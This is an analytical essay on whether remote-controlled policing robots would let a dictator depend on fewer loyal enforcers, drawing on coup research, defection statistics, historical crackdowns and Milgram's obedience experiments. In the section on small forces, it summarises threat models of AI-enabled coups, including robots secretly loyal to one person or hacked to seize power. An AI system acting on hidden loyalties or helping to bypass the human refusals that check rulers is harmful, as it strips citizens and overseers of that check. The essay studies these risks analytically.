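In 2016 Heather Roff, who studies autonomous weapons, asked on the world-politics blog Duck of Minerva what such weapons would do for an authoritarian ruler at home. Most of the debate then concerned war between states. Roff called the people who terrorise a population for a ruler "fickle" because they want money and status, and may turn on him if he stops providing them. A machine that finds and attacks opponents by itself needs neither. The ruler could stop buying his enforcers' support, and could frighten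 the powerful people who keep him in office instead of rewarding them.

Roff considered two objections. The first was that every ruler needs officials and institutions. She answered that nobody has yet seen a system of oppression that runs without people. History therefore can't rule out such a system, but it doesn't show that one would work either. The second objection was that people eventually rise up against constant terror. Roff granted that they might, but thought it would depend on the type of regime, its technology, and its access to foreign aid or free resources, such as oil. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that a dictator needs supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings unless AI loyal to him can do those jobs.

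A commenter on Roff's post applied her argument to less advanced machines: riot-control robots that still need a lot of remote human supervision. The commenter wrote that the operators could be fewer than the riot police they replace, and easier to supervise because of digital records. They would not have to be willing to risk their lives. They could also work in a few places, where a handful of armed loyalists could manage many unarmed operators. The commenter added that robots might put down protests without creating powerful symbols for the opposition, because no officer's life is at stake and the robots could use less deadly force.

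The reply is a few sentences long and offers no evidence, but machines of roughly this kind exist. According to *Policing Police Robots*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, the Chinese AnBot patrols by itself, and a remote operator can command it to grab a person with its mechanical arm or use an electric riot-control tool.

### Whose support a ruler needs

Roff started from a theory by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues. In this theory, the selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs. In a military dictatorship, the coalition may be a few dozen generals.

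A ruler can reward people with private goods, such as money and houses, which only coalition members receive, or with public goods, such as roads and courts, which everyone uses. The smaller the coalition, the more each member gets from the same sum, so rulers with small coalitions rely on private goods. A member who thinks of backing a rival has to consider that the rival, once in power, may prefer other people. If W is the size of the coalition and S the size of the selectorate, his chance of a place under the new ruler is roughly W/S. In a simplified version of the theory, he stays loyal as long as

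bribe < future rewards × (1 − W/S)

The bribe is what a rival offers an operator to change sides, and the future rewards are what the operator expects from the present ruler over the coming years.

An operator who expects $250,000 a year for ten years has $2.5 million at stake. If a rival who took power could fill the 2,000 operators' posts from 200,000 suitable people, this operator would have a 1 per cent chance of keeping his, and the rival would have to offer him about $2.5 million to switch sides. If only 4,000 people could do the job, his chance would be one in two, and $1.25 million would be enough. The theory therefore favours a small force only when the ruler can easily replace its members. A force whose members need a year's training, as Reaper crews do, does not meet that condition.

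The reply to Roff obscures this point by calling the loyal forces a regime needs its "selectorate". These forces belong to the winning coalition, and shrinking that coalition strengthens loyalty only if the selectorate stays large.

Robots probably wouldn't make the coalition smaller either. A ruler with 100,000 guards needs the support of their commanders, perhaps a few hundred people, who keep the rest in line. He doesn't need the support of any particular private. If 2,000 operators each hold 50 posts, each controls as many posts as a junior officer's whole unit. The ruler may therefore need the support of more people, even though he has far fewer enforcers.

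A smaller coalition isn't always safer, either. *Coups* (2025), a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* that extends the theory, concludes that coups are more likely when the coalition is near the size that leaves its members worst off, which is small or intermediate. Members of a tiny coalition can each become rich, and members of a very broad one benefit from good public services. Members of a coalition between those sizes get a small share of the privileges and poor services. A ruler who only partly reduces his force could leave his supporters in that position.

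### What the wage bill buys

A ruler who spends $500 million a year on wages can pay 100,000 enforcers $5,000 each or 2,000 operators $250,000 each. If either could earn $4,000 a year elsewhere, an enforcer would lose $1,000 a year by leaving and an operator would lose $246,000.

However, 2,000 operators can replace 100,000 enforcers only if each operator on duty handles 50 posts, because an operator's seat takes as many people to staff around the clock as an enforcer's post. Even Waymo has only one agent on duty for every 43 cars. The table shows how pay and dependence change with the operator-to-machine ratio when the wage bill stays at $500 million.

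| Operator-to-machine ratio | People employed | Pay each | Force lost if ten resign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1, or guards on foot | 100,000 | $5,000 | 0.01% |
| 1:5 | 20,000 | $25,000 | 0.05% |
| 1:20 | 5,000 | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| 1:50 | 2,000 | $250,000 | 0.5% |

With one operator for every five robots, which may be feasible for quiet posts, each operator earns five times as much as a guard did. That gives the operators a strong reason to stay, but 20,000 people are too many for the ruler to know or watch individually.

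The robots need mechanics too. Holding as many posts as 100,000 guards takes about 20,800 robots, and at Waymo's estimated staffing rate their depots would employ between 4,000 and 20,000 people. If the ruler pays these workers $5,000 each, they take up $20 million to $100 million of the wage bill, leaving at least $200,000 for each of the 2,000 operators. The pay argument still holds if he accepts having thousands of badly paid people repair his robots.

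High pay does not make the force as a whole more expensive for an opponent to buy. Matching a year's wages for a tenth of the force costs $50 million whether that tenth is 10,000 soldiers or 200 operators, but 200 people are easier to approach quietly.

### Ten resignations

Ten resignations remove 0.01 per cent of the force of 100,000 guards and 0.5 per cent of the force of 2,000 operators. The effect is larger when operators walk out mid-shift. Only about 417 of the 2,000 are on duty at any time, so ten of them are 2.4 per cent of the working force. If those ten walk out, 500 posts have no operator, whereas ten guards who walk out leave only ten posts empty.

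A stoppage on a quiet night may go unnoticed, because the other 407 operators can take 51 robots each instead of 50. During an uprising, each robot needs far more help, so nobody is free to take over. Both the operators and the ruler know this, so a threat to stop work is strongest then. The operators could ask for more money or for a say in how he governs.

The ruler can protect himself by employing spare operators. Hiring another 500 would reduce each operator's pay to $200,000, which still seems enough to keep them working.

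Informers can also help the ruler. Suppose that one in every 50 members of each force secretly reports to him, and that plotters recruit at random. A plot to take away 1 per cent of the big force needs 1,000 people and is almost certain to include an informer. The same share of the small force is only 20 people, and there is a 67 per cent chance that none of them is an informer. But the ruler can afford to hire a much larger share of a small force as informers. If he hires 400 of the 2,000 operators, one in five, the chance that a plot of 20 includes no informer falls to about 1 per cent. Real plotters recruit people they trust, which helps them in both forces.

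### Records and armed overseers

The reply to Roff is most convincing on supervision. A control room can record every command and camera image, whereas a lieutenant cannot see what every guard does on a dark street. The 417 operators on duty produce about 10,000 hours of recordings a day. Checking one hour in 20 would take about 100 staff, and software could choose which hours to check. Guards on foot would spend 500,000 hours a day at the same posts, mostly out of their superiors' sight.

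A reluctant operator can still disobey and blame the equipment. Links to robots sometimes fail on their own, so he can let a suspect go and say the picture froze. He can do that a few times, but if he loses his signal twice as often as the operators beside him, the pattern will show in the records.

If the ruler fell, the records would also show a court who gave each order to fire. An operator who has already harmed people therefore has good reason to keep the ruler in power. One who has not may refuse when first ordered to, because he expects a trial someday. So the records probably strengthen loyalty mainly among operators who have already taken part in repression.

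Armed overseers are a weaker safeguard. If the operators work in ten rooms with ten armed loyalists in each, filling the 100 posts around the clock takes 480 people. The guards can keep operators at their desks, but it is harder to make someone work well at gunpoint. The operators aren't quite unarmed either, since they may control robots with guns. A careful ruler would let nobody control robots near his control rooms and would put guards there instead. He would then need the 480 guards to be loyal as much as the 2,000 operators.

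### Refusing together or not at all

According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode people's influence over their institutions, a government's security forces restrain it in two ways. If the government does too much harm to the forces, or to the part of the population they come from, they may overthrow it or let others do so. The forces can also refuse particular orders, as whole organisations or as individuals.

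Remote control would greatly weaken the first restraint. If each enforcer has a household of five, the households of a force of 100,000 contain 500,000 people, or 5 per cent of a country of ten million. The households of 2,000 operators contain 10,000 people, or 0.1 per cent. A ruler could recruit all the operators from his own region and treat everyone else badly without hurting an operator's family.

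Its effect on the second restraint is harder to predict. The number of operators alone makes little difference. If each of 2,000 operators has a 10 per cent chance of refusing an order, and each decides alone, the number who refuse will almost always be between 160 and 240, so the ruler can plan for it. It is harder to plan for refusals when operators influence one another, as they do when they work in one room.

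In a hypothetical room, 40 operators can all see and hear each other. Each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing an order without encouragement, and all will refuse once two others have. There is a 6 per cent chance that two or more refuse without encouragement, and then all 40 stop. If each person's chance rises to 2 per cent, the chance that the whole room stops roughly triples to 19 per cent. Forty guards with the same reluctance, each alone at a gate, would leave at most one gate unguarded on most days.

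A ruler will try to choose operators who never set off such a chain. He has a good chance of finding them, because he needs only a few and can test them for years. But if they all come from the same village or party, they probably share limits as well as loyalty. They may carry out every order against strangers, yet all refuse when he turns on their own people. A large mixed force is less reliable day to day, but it is less likely to fail all at once because its members' limits differ.

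Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, calls desertion and mutiny "solved problems when robots predominate". But soldiers piloted the robots in the Khartiia brigade's attack, which opens the article. They had less reason to run away than infantry do, but they could still have refused to attack. Severini argues that power is moving from citizens to the firms that make such machines, and admits that these firms don't yet act together against governments. Operators who share a room would find it much easier to act together than these firms do.

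### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler from his enemies is also strong enough to remove him, and weakening it so that it can't threaten him may leave it unable to protect him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma.

A force that doesn't want to rule can also fail a ruler by standing aside when someone else takes power. Whether it stands aside depends partly on how it would fare afterwards. A competent professional army can survive the ruler's fall because it can expect the next government to need it. A guard of relatives and cronies would lose everything with him, so it fights harder to keep him in power, though probably less well.

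Rulers who worry about disloyalty tend to choose loyalty over skill. In China, five of the six men whom Xi Jinping appointed to the military's top commission in 2022 are no longer on it, according to War on the Rocks, a US defence publication. The remaining member, Zhang Shengmin, made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Meanwhile, the Chinese military is adopting AI faster, though it insists that experienced commanders are irreplaceable.

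Robots could make it easier for a ruler to choose operators for loyalty over skill. If software does the driving and aiming, a ruler can give the controls to relatives who would make poor soldiers. Simple tasks at fixed posts might suit them, though the Ukrainian commander Makar found remote gunners harder to train than ordinary ones. The ruler would still need engineers to supply the skill the relatives lack, and those engineers could expect the next government to need them too.

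Trained operators are in a similar position. They can work for almost any ruler and, unlike a policeman whom the whole neighbourhood knows, they are strangers to the people they have repressed. If the records disappear, they can go home without being identified. Standing aside is therefore safer for them than for the officers on the street, unless the ruler makes their names public.

### A few battalions

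Coups also show how dangerous a small force can be. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and notes that some needed only a few battalions, as long as other forces did not intervene. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so a staff of 2,000 operators is about as large as a few battalions, but it would command as much force at fixed posts as 100,000 guards.

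In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who wrote the report with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explained how a minority of an army can win a coup. He drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so each tries to be on the winning side. Plotters seize a radio station or a few important buildings and announce that the army supports them. If nobody contradicts them, even soldiers who prefer the old government go along, because they can't safely find out how many others feel the same way. Davidson thinks 10 per cent of a robot army would be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing.

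He was talking about autonomous robots with secret loyalties, but his arithmetic may apply even better to a remote force. Ten per cent of 2,000 operators is 200 people. When the rest hesitate, their robots stop too, as driverless taxis do when they get no answer. A confused army on foot at least has officers there who can see what is happening. But operators in a control centre can also find out more easily what everyone else thinks, because the loyal majority may be sitting in the same building.

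Forethought thinks the main danger comes from fully autonomous robots that can replace human soldiers completely. Today even a dictator relies on people, and their reluctance to obey illegal orders has been a crucial check on power. Robots loyal to one person would remove that check. The report lists several ways such robots could lead to a coup: they could put one leader's orders above the law, be secretly loyal to someone else, be hacked, or be built up in secret as a new force. Forethought thinks present military systems are not autonomous or common enough for hacking them to produce a coup.

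Remote-controlled robots still depend on people who can refuse orders, but on fewer of them. Davidson says it would be very hard for an American president to get soldiers to help him overthrow the constitution, because they expect their comrades to refuse. With remote-controlled robots, the president could look for 200 willing operators instead of thousands of soldiers. He would also have to keep the rest of the army from interfering, and 200 operators could not stop soldiers who were determined to intervene.

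A force with few operators would also be somewhat easier to keep secret. Forethought notes that building a private army has always been slow and visible because it takes so many people, and suggests that a head of state could one day use government purchasing to equip a personal guard of AI systems. A remote-controlled guard would need fewer recruits than a human one, but it would still need operators, mechanics and a place to train.

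### Operators who only approve

Most weapons in use today still have an operator. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes full autonomy in Ukraine as rare. Most systems there keep a person "in the loop", meaning the machine needs approval to act, or "on the loop", meaning it acts unless the person stops it. Software mostly steers drones through jamming, avoids collisions or guides the last stretch of an attack.

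An operator who doesn't want to obey can refuse more easily when the machine waits for approval, because he can do nothing and pretend that he was slow or distracted. When the machine goes ahead by itself, doing nothing lets the attack happen. To stop it, he has to notice it in time, decide that it is wrong and press a button, and the system records that he pressed it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that this kind of supervision breaks down in realistic conditions. People tend to trust the machine's judgement, have little time to decide, and cannot keep up with its speed, so they end up approving its decisions with little scrutiny. The Cipher Brief warns of the same risk as the number of AI recommendations grows. Both are concerned with mistakes in war, but the effect would also help a ruler who fears refusal, because operators who hardly look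 at each decision will seldom find one they can't accept.

An operator with 50 armed robots could hardly review every decision before the robots acted. If each robot made one decision an hour about a person, he would have 72 seconds for each decision, with no breaks. At six an hour per robot, he would have 12 seconds. Assigning many robots to each operator lets a ruler employ few enough operators to pay them richly, but it also pushes him towards machines that act unless somebody objects.

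In June 2026 British defence officials were considering lifting the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). Other NATO countries were debating similar changes, and drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming interfered. A ruler who used such machines at home would no longer need an operator's consent for each shot, but he would still need people willing to send the machines out.

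## Defections, palace guards and small technical forces in history

Soldiers and police have often had to choose between their ruler and a crowd, and political scientists have counted how often they chose each. There is no similar record for small groups of robot operators, because no ruler has yet relied on one to survive an uprising.

### How often security forces defect

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. The paper counted a defection only when the execution of orders broke down on a large scale, not when individuals deserted. Defections occurred in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of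 the successful violent ones.

Their most striking estimate is that defections multiply a nonviolent campaign's odds of success by 46. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if a campaign without defections is half as likely to succeed as to fail, a similar campaign with defections is 23 times as likely to succeed as to fail. The estimate rests on only 94 campaigns, so its exact size means little. Among all campaigns that governments met with violence, defections multiplied the odds of success by about four.

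A bigger problem is that the data describe each campaign in its peak year, so they don't show whether soldiers defected before the ruler began to lose or because he was losing. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge this, and also that their list probably favours successful campaigns, because a movement that the police crush in its first week leaves few records. Nearly half of the nonviolent successes happened without large-scale defections, so a ruler can fall even when most of his forces stay loyal.

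*Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak, 2020) used a later version of the same data, covering 144 campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006. Information on defection was missing for more than a third of the campaign-years. In 22 per cent of the rest, part of the security forces openly joined the opposition.

Soldiers can also disobey without changing sides. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the government or stop supporting it, whereas violent campaigns make desertion and side-switching more likely. Shirking is the easiest of these for a remote operator, who can claim that the video froze. He has less reason to desert than a soldier in the field because nobody is shooting at him. Robots might therefore prevent the desertion and side-switching that violent campaigns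 provoke, but not the other forms of disloyalty that peaceful campaigns provoke.

All these rates apply only to governments that faced a serious challenge. Major nonviolent uprisings occur in fewer than 4 per cent of the years that countries spend under autocratic rule, and nearly 60 per cent of autocratic governments have never faced one. The data exclude forces that frighten everyone into staying at home and forces that would have refused to shoot but never received the order, and outside observers would see both as equally loyal.

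Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, studied an even narrower group, forty "dictator's endgames" between 1946 and 2014 in which at least 1,000 people had joined protests that the government had tried and failed to end by repression. They argue that the type of regime and the military's record of human rights abuses explain much about whether soldiers shoot or defect. Past abuses may matter because soldiers fear being put on trial.

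### Rival forces and foreign sponsors

A ruler who fears his own army can set up a rival force to keep it in check, a common form of coup-proofing. De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) found that coup attempts fail more often against rulers who have such forces. The article combined data from many countries with 16 case studies, according to Hamilton College. Rival forces help mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist the plotters, and less by stopping the plotters from coordinating.

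However, rival forces did not make coup attempts rarer, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. De Bruin later used more than 2,200 sources to build a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, as she explained in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions*. A reviewer of her book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) wrote that his own research had also left him unimpressed with rival forces as a way to prevent coups.

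A remote-controlled force would be a new rival to the army, and a threatening one because it would be meant to replace soldiers. The army would have a reason to act against the ruler before the robots worked. He would be most vulnerable while he was still hiring operators and building control rooms, because the new force could already alarm the generals but could not yet protect him.

Coup-proofing can also backfire during an uprising. *Military Defection* (Dahl, 2016) found that security forces are more likely to defect under rulers who use a broad set of coup-proofing measures. Such rulers tend to promote relatives, discourage joint training and move officers around, which leaves the army weak and resentful.

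Dworschak argues that defection depends on how a ruler treats his forces, not on how many he has. India has many separate forces because it faces both Pakistan and several insurgencies, and each force has its own training and equipment. In countries with little risk of a coup, his model predicts that the chance of a defection in a given campaign-year falls from 76 per cent with a single force to 14 per cent with a moderately specialised set of forces. Where the risk of a coup is high, dividing the forces probably makes defection more likely. The 76 per cent is a prediction for an unusual country, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. India has by far the most specialised forces in the data, and leaving it out weakens the result slightly.

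A remote force could reduce or increase the risk of defection. Its operators would be specialists with good equipment, which should make them less likely to defect. But if the ruler pays for them by neglecting everyone else, he adds to the grievances of the police and soldiers he still needs for searches and arrests.

Foreign equipment does not secure loyalty by itself. Casey's *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020) examines every autocratic government that had a great-power sponsor between 1946 and 2010. Support from the United States, France or Britain was not associated with a government's survival, but Soviet support reduced the risk of collapse. Casey attributes this to the methods of preventing coups that Moscow imposed on its clients, which included putting party officials and secret policemen inside military units.

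Casey's result supports the idea that a ruler should watch his operators closely, but it is not evidence that the robots themselves will make anyone loyal.

### Five forces and their orders

Statistics can't show why a particular force obeyed or refused. The five cases in the table differ in how rulers recruited their forces and what those forces did.

| Case | Force | Its task | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
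| Leipzig, East Germany, October 1989 | About 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militia | Break up a march | Let about 70,000 people pass |
| Tunisia, January 2011 | The regular army | Back up the police against an uprising | Guarded buildings |
| Bahrain, February and March 2011 | Mostly Sunni police and soldiers, many from abroad | Clear a protest camp | Cleared it, killing several people |
| Niger, July 2023 | The presidential guard | Protect the president | Locked him in his residence |
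| Iran, January 2026 | Revolutionary Guards, Basij militia and police | Put down nationwide protests | Killed thousands of people |

In Leipzig, the refusal was partly indecision. East Germany's leaders wanted the Monday march of 9 October stopped, and people in the city expected shooting. Some of the local factory workers who served in the militia stayed away. When the crowd was far larger than the police had planned for, Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the local party, telephoned Berlin for instructions. No clear answer came in time, so he let the march go ahead. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had also made clear that his troops would not rescue the government. Dworschak cites research that links Gorbachev's inaction to large-scale defections in East Germany.

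A remote force would remove some of the factors that mattered in Leipzig. Operators in the capital would not recognise workmates in the crowd, and the ruler could give them orders directly instead of waiting for a local official to call. But an unexpectedly large crowd could still overwhelm the operators.

Under President Habib Bourguiba, who funded a capable army, Tunisian soldiers put down uprisings in 1978 and 1984. The army resented the work, but Dworschak notes that no soldiers disobeyed. Bourguiba's successor, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, kept the army small and underfunded and relied on the interior ministry's police. In 2010 and 2011 the police shot protesters for weeks without stopping the uprising. Ben Ali then sent in soldiers who lacked the training and equipment for riots. They protected buildings but would not join the repression, and Ben Ali fled the country.

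Ben Ali apparently never gave the army an explicit order to fire, and the army apparently never openly defied one. Soldiers can let a ruler fall by carrying out only the duties they don't object to. But many Tunisians believed at the time that the army's commander had refused an order, and that belief may have mattered as much as what actually happened.

Bahrain's ruling family is Sunni, and most of the country's citizens are Shia. The family kept most Shia out of the army and police and recruited Sunnis from countries such as Pakistan, Jordan and Yemen. On 17 February 2011, police stormed the protest camp at the Pearl Roundabout in Manama before dawn and killed four people. A month later, about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 Emirati police arrived to guard important sites while Bahrain's own forces cleared the roundabout for good. Few of the men sent to clear the roundabout had relatives among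 the protesters, and the foreign recruits could lose their jobs and homes if the ruling family fell.

Bahrain is the best historical evidence that a ruler can choose people who will shoot, but it does not show that he can manage with few of them. The country had roughly 20,000 soldiers, police and guardsmen for about 1.2 million inhabitants, or 16 per 1,000, which is close to the planners' benchmark of 20, and it still asked its neighbours for help.

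*Foreign legionnaires and military mutinies* (2025) used global data from 1948 to 2015 and found that mutinies become more likely when a government starts to recruit foreign soldiers, because local soldiers fear for their promotions. Once the foreigners are in place, they can reduce the effect of other grievances by taking over tasks that local soldiers dislike. Robots might similarly alarm soldiers when they arrive and later spare them work they dislike.

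Niger's presidential guard was small and well equipped, and it worked close to the president. In March 2021 it fought off an attack on the palace two days before President Mohamed Bazoum took office. In July 2023 it held Bazoum prisoner. Its commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, reportedly expected Bazoum to dismiss him. The guardsmen followed Tchiani, and the army's leaders accepted the coup the next day, saying they wanted to avoid fighting between the forces.

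For two years, the guard's loyalty to its commander had looked like loyalty to the president. A ruler with 2,000 operators would face the same risk from whoever ran the control rooms. He could divide the rooms among several commanders, but each would then have a smaller force and would have to watch the others.

Support troops can bring down a ruler too. CAPSAT, a unit of Madagascar's army that handles personnel, administration and technical services, helped Andry Rajoelina take power in 2009. On 11 October 2025, after weeks of protests, its soldiers called on other forces to refuse orders to shoot, and went into the capital with the protesters. Three days later, one of its colonels took power from him. The mechanics and administrators of a robot fleet would also have access to its machines, and would be paid less than the operators.

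In Iran, protests over the collapse of the currency began in late December 2025 and spread across the country. On 8 and 9 January the security forces fired into crowds while the government shut down the internet. The government later reported about 3,100 deaths, and human rights groups put the number much higher. No large unit changed sides. The Revolutionary Guards have their own command, businesses and recruitment, separate from the regular army, and many of their members would fear trial under another government. The internet shutdown makes it hard to know how many men stayed home or fired over people's heads.

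The Guards alone have well over 100,000 members, and the Basij adds a large number of volunteers. Iran's rulers survived the protests with a force that was both selected and very large. Neither Bahrain nor Iran is evidence that a ruler must keep a force small to select its members.

### Better weapons and fewer loyal men

Weapons changed how many loyal people a ruler needs long before remote-controlled robots existed. In *Jumping the Gun*, Hariri and Wingender (2023) traced when countries adopted 29 military technologies between 1820 and 2010, from small arms and machine guns to tanks and combat helicopters, and compared this with the countries' chances of becoming democracies. They write in *The Perils of Modern Arms* that advanced weapons let "a small loyal force" hold off large numbers of unarmed protesters. Wingender told Scientia that modern autocrats need "fewer loyal men".

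At the same level of income per person, autocracies with more advanced weapons than the median autocracy were half as likely to become democracies as the rest. The University of Copenhagen's announcement of Hariri and Wingender's study, copied on ScienceBlog, puts the difference in the yearly chance of democratisation between the best-armed and worst-armed autocracies at about 1.3 percentage points. A country with a 3 per cent yearly chance would have a 60 per cent chance of becoming a democracy within 30 years, compared with 40 per cent for a country with a 1.7 per cent yearly chance.

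Weapons may not be the cause, since a ruler who expects trouble may buy more of them. Hariri and Wingender therefore predicted each country's weapons from those of other countries, giving more weight to nearer ones, because a ruler's neighbours don't choose their weapons according to his domestic problems. The method works only if neighbours' weapons affect his country's politics through his own arsenal and not, for example, through trade or war.

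Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) repeated the analysis for the Institute for Replication in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*. The main result held when they gave recent technologies more weight or left out individual countries, decades or regions. They were less sure of the checks meant to show that neighbours' weapons are unrelated to national income, trade or war. When they calculated the probabilities differently, some of those links appeared unlikely to be due to chance.

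The study also measures when a state first adopted a weapon, not how many people used it. A country could buy tanks and keep as many policemen as before. The result is about surviving uprisings, so it provides little evidence about everyday control.

Hariri and Wingender suggest that new weapons can also have a slower effect, by reducing how much rulers need their people. European rulers once needed mass armies and had to grant rights in return for taxes and conscription. Tanks and aircraft made those armies obsolete and removed much of the pressure to grant rights. Poor countries bought such weapons within decades of their invention, long before they caught up economically. If robots spread as quickly, a ruler could stop needing large numbers of policemen before the population had gained any other way to constrain him.

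### Bombers instead of garrisons in Iraq

Britain tried to replace a garrison with a small technical force in Iraq in the 1920s. It had taken the country from the Ottoman Empire in the First World War and kept about 60,000 British and Indian troops there in 1920. Iraq had just under three million inhabitants, so there were roughly 20 troops per 1,000 people, a density that planners later adopted as a benchmark. The garrison could not contain the revolt that broke out that summer, and Britain had to bring in large reinforcements from India.

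Winston Churchill, who became colonial secretary in 1921, wanted a cheaper way to control Iraq, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) offered one. The RAF took command there in October 1922 with eight squadrons of aircraft, some armoured cars and far fewer infantry battalions than before. By the end of the decade the British and Indian infantry had left. Military spending fell from about £20 million a year to under £2 million.

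Britain replaced the garrison with local forces as well as airmen. It paid several thousand levies (local soldiers under British officers), many of whom were from the Assyrian Christian minority. The new Iraqi state raised an army of about 7,500 men and several thousand police. Not counting the airmen, these forces probably had between 15,000 and 20,000 men, or five to seven per 1,000 inhabitants, about the same density as in India's campaign in Punjab. The number of enforcers on the ground fell by perhaps two-thirds or three-quarters, and most were no longer British or Indian.

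The RAF bombed tribes as punishment for defying the government or refusing to pay taxes. Officials first summoned the tribe's sheikhs. If they didn't come, aircraft dropped warnings and then bombed villages and herds until the tribe gave in. Late in 1923 the RAF bombed tribes around Samawa, in southern Iraq, to make them submit, and killed more than 100 people in two days. Bombing could not make these tribes pay their taxes, because they were too poor.

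The RAF could make life impossible in a village from the air, but governing it still required people on the ground. Pilots could not see who had paid their taxes, and they relied on officers living in the districts to tell them which tribe was which. Police and tax collectors had to go in afterwards. In Iraq's Kurdish north, the RAF repeatedly bombed Sheikh Mahmud Barzanji, who had declared himself king, and his town of Sulaymaniyah, but troops still had to march in to take the town. Mahmud withdrew to the mountains and went on causing trouble until the early 1930s.

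Aircraft probably reduced the number of soldiers needed more by carrying troops than by bombing. In February 1923, when Kirkuk seemed in danger, the RAF flew several hundred Sikh soldiers there. Such airlifts let a few battalions do the work of many scattered garrisons. A ruler can't use robots to reduce troop numbers in this way unless he also has people to send.

Air control was only partly remote, because the crews flew over the people they bombed and came under rifle fire. But the crews did not have to face or hear those people, and hardly any refused to bomb them. Lionel Charlton, the RAF's senior staff officer in Iraq, was an exception. After seeing wounded bombing victims in a hospital at Diwaniya, he objected to the policy and asked to go home. The RAF replaced him and continued the bombing.

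Charlton's protest did little to disrupt the bombing, which could give a ruler some encouragement. But the British airmen were bombing foreigners in a country they would leave after a tour of duty. Most of a ruler's operators would belong to the population they were repressing, unless he recruited them abroad as Bahrain did.

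## Whether people obey more readily at a distance

The British airmen who bombed Iraqi villages seldom refused orders, but we can't tell from their record whether distance made them more obedient. Psychologists have studied the question in the laboratory by giving people the same order and varying how close they are to the victim.

### Milgram's rooms

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran the best-known of these experiments in 1961 and 1962. A volunteer tested another person, the learner, on word pairs and gave him a stronger electric shock for each mistake, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the usual version, the learner sat in the next room, cried out and eventually fell silent, while an experimenter in the same room as the volunteer told him to go on.

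Milgram changed this arrangement many times. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of his 23 conditions, with 740 volunteers. Overall, 44 per cent gave the strongest shock, but the proportion ranged from 1 in 40 to 37 in 40 depending on the condition. The table lists the conditions relevant to remote control.

| Arrangement | Volunteers who went on to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, not crying out | 26 of 40 |
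| Learner in the next room, crying out (the usual version) | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Volunteer holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Volunteer reads out the words and someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves, with a telephone number | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves, with recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Two fellow volunteers, both actors, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
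| Learner is the volunteer's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |

Bringing the learner into the room cut the number who obeyed from 25 to 16. With groups of 40, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. But obedience fell with each step closer to the learner, and closeness still mattered after Haslam and colleagues allowed for 13 other differences between the conditions.

Hearing the learner through the wall made almost no difference. An operator who hears a man plead through a robot's microphone may be in a similar position, except that the operator can also see the man. Mel Slater and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2006, with a computer-generated woman as the learner. All 11 people who could communicate with her only by text gave every shock, while 6 of the 23 who saw and heard her stopped early. The groups were too small to rule out chance, and everyone knew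 she wasn't real.

### Who else is in the room

A control room also changes how close an enforcer is to his superior. When Milgram's experimenter left the room, most volunteers stopped before the end. Milgram wrote that some kept giving weak shocks while assuring the experimenter by telephone that they were following instructions. The supervision and recordings in a control room would make this deception harder.

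In 2024 Dolinski and Grzyb, psychologists in Wrocław, randomly assigned 160 volunteers to share a room with the experimenter, the learner, both or neither. They ended the test at 150 volts to spare the volunteers. People obeyed more when the experimenter was in the room and less when the learner was. Their explanation is that volunteers want neither to hurt the learner nor to offend the experimenter, and that who is in the room affects which of the two they do. By this reasoning, a control room should produce the most obedience, because the superior is present and the victim is not.

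Dividing the work may raise obedience further. In Milgram's experiments, almost everyone kept taking part when another person gave the shocks. Reaper crews already split the job between a pilot, a sensor operator and analysts elsewhere, and each of them can think of the killing as partly someone else's act.

Putting operators together has a drawback for the ruler, though. When two apparent colleagues refused, 36 of 40 volunteers stopped too. This is some evidence that a couple of refusals could spread through a control room, although the experimenter, unlike a ruler, could not punish anyone.

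Milgram's figures call for some caution. Many volunteers seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, and tape recordings show that the experimenter often pressed people harder than the published script allowed, as Haslam and colleagues acknowledge. Grzyb pointed out in Medical Xpress (2024) that Milgram tested distance only on men and compared conditions he had run at different times. Grzyb's own experiment with Dolinski avoids both problems. The general result has held up fairly well. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, an open textbook, describes a partial replication in which 70 per cent of people went past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's version.

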